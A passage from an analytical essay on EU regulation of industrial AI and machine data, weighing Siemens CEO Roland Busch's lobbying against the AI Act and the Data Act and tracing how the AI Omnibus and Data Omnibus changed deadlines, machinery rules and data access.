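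How much this burdens manufacturers depends on their customers. A standard clause in the sales contract will cover many new machines, although the law voids grossly unfair terms that one company imposes on another. Machines sold years ago are harder to cover, because the manufacturer may have to go back and ask the customer. Siemens fears that customers who refuse will leave it with fragmented training data. It wants the law to entitle manufacturers to use the data without a contract. A milder change, allowing use for safety and product improvement unless the customer objects, would address most of the harm Siemens describes.

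### The case for the rules

The best argument for regulating AI in machines is that older machine law did not foresee it. An engineer can exhaustively test a conventional safety switch, which does the same thing every time, but a system that learns can change after the test. A worker near a robot arm can't inspect its software and has to rely on someone else having done so. In the recitals of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union names such systems' dependence on data and their opacity among the reasons accidents may become more likely and more serious. It also cites a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in the previous machinery law.

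Industry can reply that the Machinery Regulation already covers these faults, so they don't justify applying the AI Act on top of it. That is mostly right. The AI Act's main addition is its rules on training data. If a camera system's training data includes few people in wheelchairs, the robot may fail to stop for one, and a duty to check the data could reveal this before anyone gets hurt. But a robot that runs into wheelchair users also breaks the Machinery Regulation, and legislators could add a duty to check training data to that law. The BDI wants this kind of solution. It argues that products under the listed safety laws pose "some of the lowest fundamental rights risks" but face some of the heaviest duties, and that any further AI rules belong in the sector laws. *The EU's Apply AI Strategy Must Address the Issue of Double Regulation*, a paper by the electrical industry association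 ZVEI, calls for taking industrial AI out of the AI Act altogether.

The case for the Data Act is that without it, manufacturers control customers' access to machine data even though they have no legal right to that data. A car-parts company that cannot get vibration readings from its own machines has to buy maintenance from the manufacturer at the manufacturer's price. In FIA Region I's *European business associations urge strong and ambitious implementation of the Data Act*, a joint statement from September 2025, business groups urged the Commission not to delay or soften the law and warned that "vague references to trade secrets" could shut smaller service providers out. FIA Region I, one of the signatories, represents motoring clubs and has its own interest in access to car data.

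Siemens replies that companies, unlike consumers, can protect their own interests. It argues that industrial customers already negotiate access to data, and cites a data alliance it formed with machine builders. It wants the Data Act's access rules to stop applying between businesses. The claim that customers can negotiate access is plausible for a carmaker that buys hundreds of machines, but much less so for a workshop that buys two. Siemens's evidence also comes from companies that chose to share data, so we can learn little from it about customers whose suppliers refused. An exemption for contracts between large companies would fit the argument better.

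The cost of compliance is a stronger objection. Trains and buildings contain thousands of sensors, and Siemens says it must check the metadata, security and possible personal content of each signal. It predicts that manufacturers will respond by installing fewer sensors. Some may, because the Data Act does not require a manufacturer to collect or store data that its product would otherwise discard. But manufacturers also need sensor data for their own services, which limits how many sensors they can leave out.

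### Horizontal or sector-specific rules

In EU jargon, a horizontal rule applies to many kinds of product, and a vertical or sector-specific rule applies to only one. In its 2024 recommendations, Siemens stated "our preference for horizontal requirements". It recommended making any necessary new requirements horizontal and using vertical rules only where specific targets called for them. The AI Act looks much like this, with one set of AI requirements for machines, lifts and medical devices instead of a different set for each.

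Siemens can partly defend its later position. Its examples of horizontal requirements in 2024 were mostly administrative, such as product marking and the content of the declaration of conformity. It also wanted laws not to repeat one another, and the AI Act repeats parts of the Machinery Regulation. But in the 2024 paper, Siemens proposed to fix repetition by keeping the common rule and removing the copy from the product law. Taking industrial AI out of the AI Act would instead remove the common rule and leave the requirements in product laws. A company that makes factory controls, building technology and medical devices could then face several versions of the same AI requirement, which Siemens had warned against.

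The BDI saw this danger. It wants AI requirements to move into the sector laws, but with a guarantee that no sector's rules go beyond the AI Act and that all sectors use the same definition of the state of the art. This would keep most of the benefit of a horizontal law while letting each industry use its existing procedures. It would also take years of separate negotiations, during which a manufacturer would not know exactly which rules its next robot has to meet.

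Siemens's objection to the Data Act, however, does not conflict with its 2024 preference for horizontal rules. The exemption it wants is itself horizontal, because it would cover dealings between businesses in machines, trains and buildings alike rather than create separate data rules for each.

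## What Busch asked for and what the EU changed

Between 2024 and 2026, Busch and Siemens asked the EU for four different remedies:

- **More time.** The law stays as it is, and companies have to comply later.
- **A moratorium.** Legislators suspend the law while they reconsider it.
- **Revision.** Legislators change what the law requires.
- **Exemption.** The law no longer covers industrial AI, or dealings between businesses.

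A robot maker that gets two more years still has to meet every requirement afterwards, while an exempt robot maker never does.

### From more time to a moratorium

In its March 2024 recommendations to the EU institutions, Siemens mostly asked for time. It wrote that industry would need "sufficient time" to comply with the Data Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, and that any revisions should fit the existing rules. It also proposed that companies get longer to comply whenever the Commission is late with guidance they need. One of its examples was a set of answers on the EU's sustainable finance rules, which came out in December, when companies were already finalising their reports. None of the examples concerned AI, but the AI Act soon had the same problem because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

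A year later, in the ten-point plan for the next German government, which carries Busch's name, Siemens went much further and asked for a moratorium on EU rules that hold back innovation. It gave the same three laws as examples. To get an EU regulation suspended, a German government would have to persuade the Commission to propose a suspension, then find majorities among the member states and in the European Parliament.

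A moratorium would also have favoured manufacturers in the dispute over machine data, because they would have kept their control over access to the data while legislators reconsidered the Data Act. The same list of requests includes legal certainty in the use of data and AI, which companies would hardly have had with three major laws on hold.

### The appeal Busch refused to sign

In a joint interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung in July 2025, Busch and Klein asked the EU to revise the AI Act and the data rules that overlap with it. They wanted the EU to reform its data rules before it invested in data centres. According to Techzine, Busch said Europe had "a treasure trove of data" it could not yet use. He refused to join other chief executives in asking for a delay to the AI Act because he thought a delay did not go far enough.

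Press accounts differ on which appeal he meant. Business Today, which carried a Reuters report, describes an open letter signed by Alphabet and Meta, among others. Techzine mentions a letter from Google and Meta, but also an appeal for a two-year delay by 46 European chief executives, including the heads of Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI company Mistral. The European appeal seems likelier, since the head of Siemens was an obvious person to ask, but neither report makes clear which one he meant.

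His reason makes sense for either letter, because a delay would have left every requirement he objected to in place. But a few weeks later he signed the chief executives' letter asking the EU to postpone the Data Act by two years. By then the law was about to apply and there was no time to rewrite it, so he was apparently willing to accept a delay instead.

Busch got neither that summer. The Commission ruled out pausing the AI Act, and the Data Act began to apply in September as planned.

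### General-purpose models

The 46 chief executives wanted to postpone the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, on 2 August 2025. Since then, providers of new models have had to document them, give technical information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, got its enforcement powers only a year later.

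There is little record of what Busch thought about these duties. Neither the AI chapter of Siemens's 2024 recommendations nor the demands listed at the front of the ten-point plan mention general-purpose models. According to Techzine and Business Today, he criticised the AI Act as a whole in the July interview and talked mostly about data. Busch and Siemens may have said little about the duties because Siemens has mainly bought general-purpose models, and the duties entitle it to information about what it buys.

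The AI Omnibus did not change the duties either, according to the law firm Cooley. It did give the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office could therefore one day supervise the assistants that Siemens builds on the industrial foundation model it is developing with Microsoft, if that model counts as general-purpose and Siemens counts as its provider. There is no sign that Busch influenced this part of the law.

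### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of an "omnibus", a package that changes several laws at once. It wanted to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems because the harmonised standards were not ready, and companies would have had to prove that they complied without knowing the benchmarks. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated the AI part from the package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

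| Duties | Original date | Date since the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems by use, such as recruitment or electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Besides more time, machine builders got a change in how the AI Act applies to their products. Annex I of the Act lists product safety laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, most of those requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the safety law for that product. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, as both law firms report. Trains have been in Section B from the start, so Siemens's rail business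 already had the treatment machine builders wanted.

The maker of the robot that stops for people will therefore deal mainly with one law, which ends the double regulation. The maker will still face AI requirements, because the Commission has to add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reproduces Parliament's announcement of the deal, also mentions safeguards for an equivalent level of protection. The deal is an exemption from the AI Act's procedures more than from its substance. Nobody will know how strict the new requirements are until the Commission writes them.

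Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or optimises performance is no longer automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. This should help the supplier of the model that predicts bearing failures, because the risk of damage to the spindle alone probably no longer makes that model a safety component. The Omnibus also softened companies' duty to train staff. They must now support employees' understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

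Eleven other product laws remain in Section A, including those on lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where such a law already has equivalent AI requirements, but it must decide case by case. AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply also remains high-risk, and Siemens sells technology for power grids.

The AI Omnibus did not satisfy Busch. About a month after it entered into force, he called on the EU to approve new AI technologies faster and said regulation must not slow AI development, trend.at reported.

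### How much was Busch's doing?

Busch had little influence on the new dates. In November 2025, five months before his warning at the Hannover fair about investment, the Commission had already proposed both as the latest dates on which the duties could begin. The reason for the delay was that companies need guidance before they can comply, which Siemens had argued in 2024. But the point is fairly obvious, and Cooley reports that member states and other companies were raising it too.

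Busch has a better claim to some credit for the machinery change, which the Commission had not proposed. In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened the Hannover fair by promising to push for easier AI rules and, if possible, to take industrial AI out of the "overly restrictive framework" of the AI Act. Busch gave his warning at the same fair. Less than three weeks later, the negotiators agreed on the machinery change. Henrik Bork, a consultant and columnist for All About Industries, connects the deal with Siemens's threat, Merz's direct intervention in Brussels and lobbying by other European companies.

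The timing suggests that Busch may have influenced the changes, but Bork offers no evidence from the negotiations. The BDI had asked in 2025 for AI requirements to move into the sector laws, and ZVEI wanted industrial AI excluded from the AI Act. Busch has held posts in both associations, so it is hard to separate his influence from theirs.

Lobbyists have cited Busch. In early 2026, one wrote to a contact in German politics asking for a pause in the AI Act and cited Busch's warning that Germany was losing its status as a competitive industrial hub. The same lobbyist wanted the EU to delay and review its rule that users must be able to replace portable batteries themselves, which affects AI glasses. This is direct evidence that other people found Busch's argument useful, but not that it changed a vote, and the EU did not pause the Act. It also shows that companies can use an argument about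 factories even when their products have little to do with factories.

Busch probably made it easier for Merz to take up the cause, and Merz could put pressure on other governments as no chief executive can. Even so, Merz wanted an exemption for industrial AI and got one only for machinery.

### Objections to the changes

Unions, consumer organisations and many civil society groups opposed the Commission's digital package. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that critics called the package the biggest step backwards for digital fundamental rights.

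The most serious problem with the postponement is its effect on people outside factories. The delay is 12 months for regulated products but 16 months for the listed uses, which include recruitment and policing. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, she will not have the protection that the original dates would have given her. Nothing in Busch's complaint about machines justifies this. Supporters of the delay can reply that without standards, employers and software companies would not have known how to comply. That is a good reason to postpone technical requirements such as accuracy testing, but not the employer's duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to assess them.

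The TÜV Association argues that the Act should keep uniform rules, an objection that applies directly to machinery. Some sectors may end up with weaker AI requirements once these move into product laws. However, the Commission has to preserve an equivalent level of safety. Whether it does so for machinery depends mainly on whether it adds a duty to check training data.

Parliament's negotiators defended the result as balanced. Michael McNamara, a liberal from Ireland, pointed out that the same law bans AI apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said it showed that "politics can move just as quickly as technology". But firms in a Politico survey of 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies called the EU's simplification drive too slow, too costly and too complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost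 no one*).

### The Data Omnibus

The EU has done less about Busch's complaints about data. The Commission's November 2025 package also contained the Data Omnibus, which would amend the Data Act, the GDPR and the rules on reporting cyber incidents. It would let manufacturers withhold trade secrets that were likely to leak to companies in countries with weaker protection. This would partly meet Siemens's objection about competitors, but it would not cover rivals inside the EU.

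The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Agreeing on one may be difficult, since Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

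Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position but could not block it. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the German government mainly criticised the position for protecting trade secrets too weakly. Austria had objected earlier that month. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), a government press release, calls for clear rules on requests for data that involve trade secrets, and for easier use of non-personal product data in AI. Austria also doubted that future Commission guidelines would give companies enough legal certainty. These demands are very close to Busch's.

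The Council's position would also strengthen Siemens's complaint that the Data Act is in one respect stricter than the GDPR. It would amend the GDPR to state that companies may develop AI with personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, although people could object. Companies would still need the customer's agreement to use machine data unless the final law also relaxes the Data Act.

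The EU could also remove this inconsistency by protecting personal data better, which digital rights groups would prefer. In *KI*, the privacy organisation noyb calls an earlier draft of the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) blames a lobbying campaign by large technology companies, with support from Germany and Ireland. Much of the dispute is about data that Busch's argument does not depend on. The critics have also had some success. The Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the EU's data protection authorities objected. The member states kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

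The Council moved away from what Siemens wants on reporting cyber incidents. The Commission had proposed a single EU portal for these reports, but the member states prefer one portal per country, which is less convenient for a company with subsidiaries in all 27.

The Commission's plans for industrial AI got a friendlier reception at the end of November, when Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft EU strategy and asked for concrete implementation, although a strategy cannot change the Data Act.

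### What he still wanted in November 2026

When dpa asked Busch that month what would help, he talked about data law and did not mention the AI Act. He wanted a "fundamental correction" that would let manufacturers use the data from their products and protect trade secrets effectively, the Pforzheimer-Zeitung reported. Perhaps the AI Omnibus had dealt with what bothered him most about the AI Act, but the Data Omnibus was also the law he could still influence.

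His third wish was a truly uniform European market. He said a company that launches a new technology or platform today has to comply with different laws and requirements in 27 countries. He saw a "glimmer of hope" in enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine member states adopt common rules without waiting for the rest, which can join later.

This could help where the member states still have separate national laws. If nine of them replaced theirs with a single shared law, a company would face 19 sets of rules instead of 27. It would not help much with the Data Act, which already applies in every member state. A group of nine could not simply exempt its own manufacturers from it.

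Enhanced cooperation can also be slow. The best-known example in business law is the unitary patent, which protects an invention in many member states through a single registration. The EU authorised 25 states to go ahead with it in 2011, but companies could not get one until 2023.
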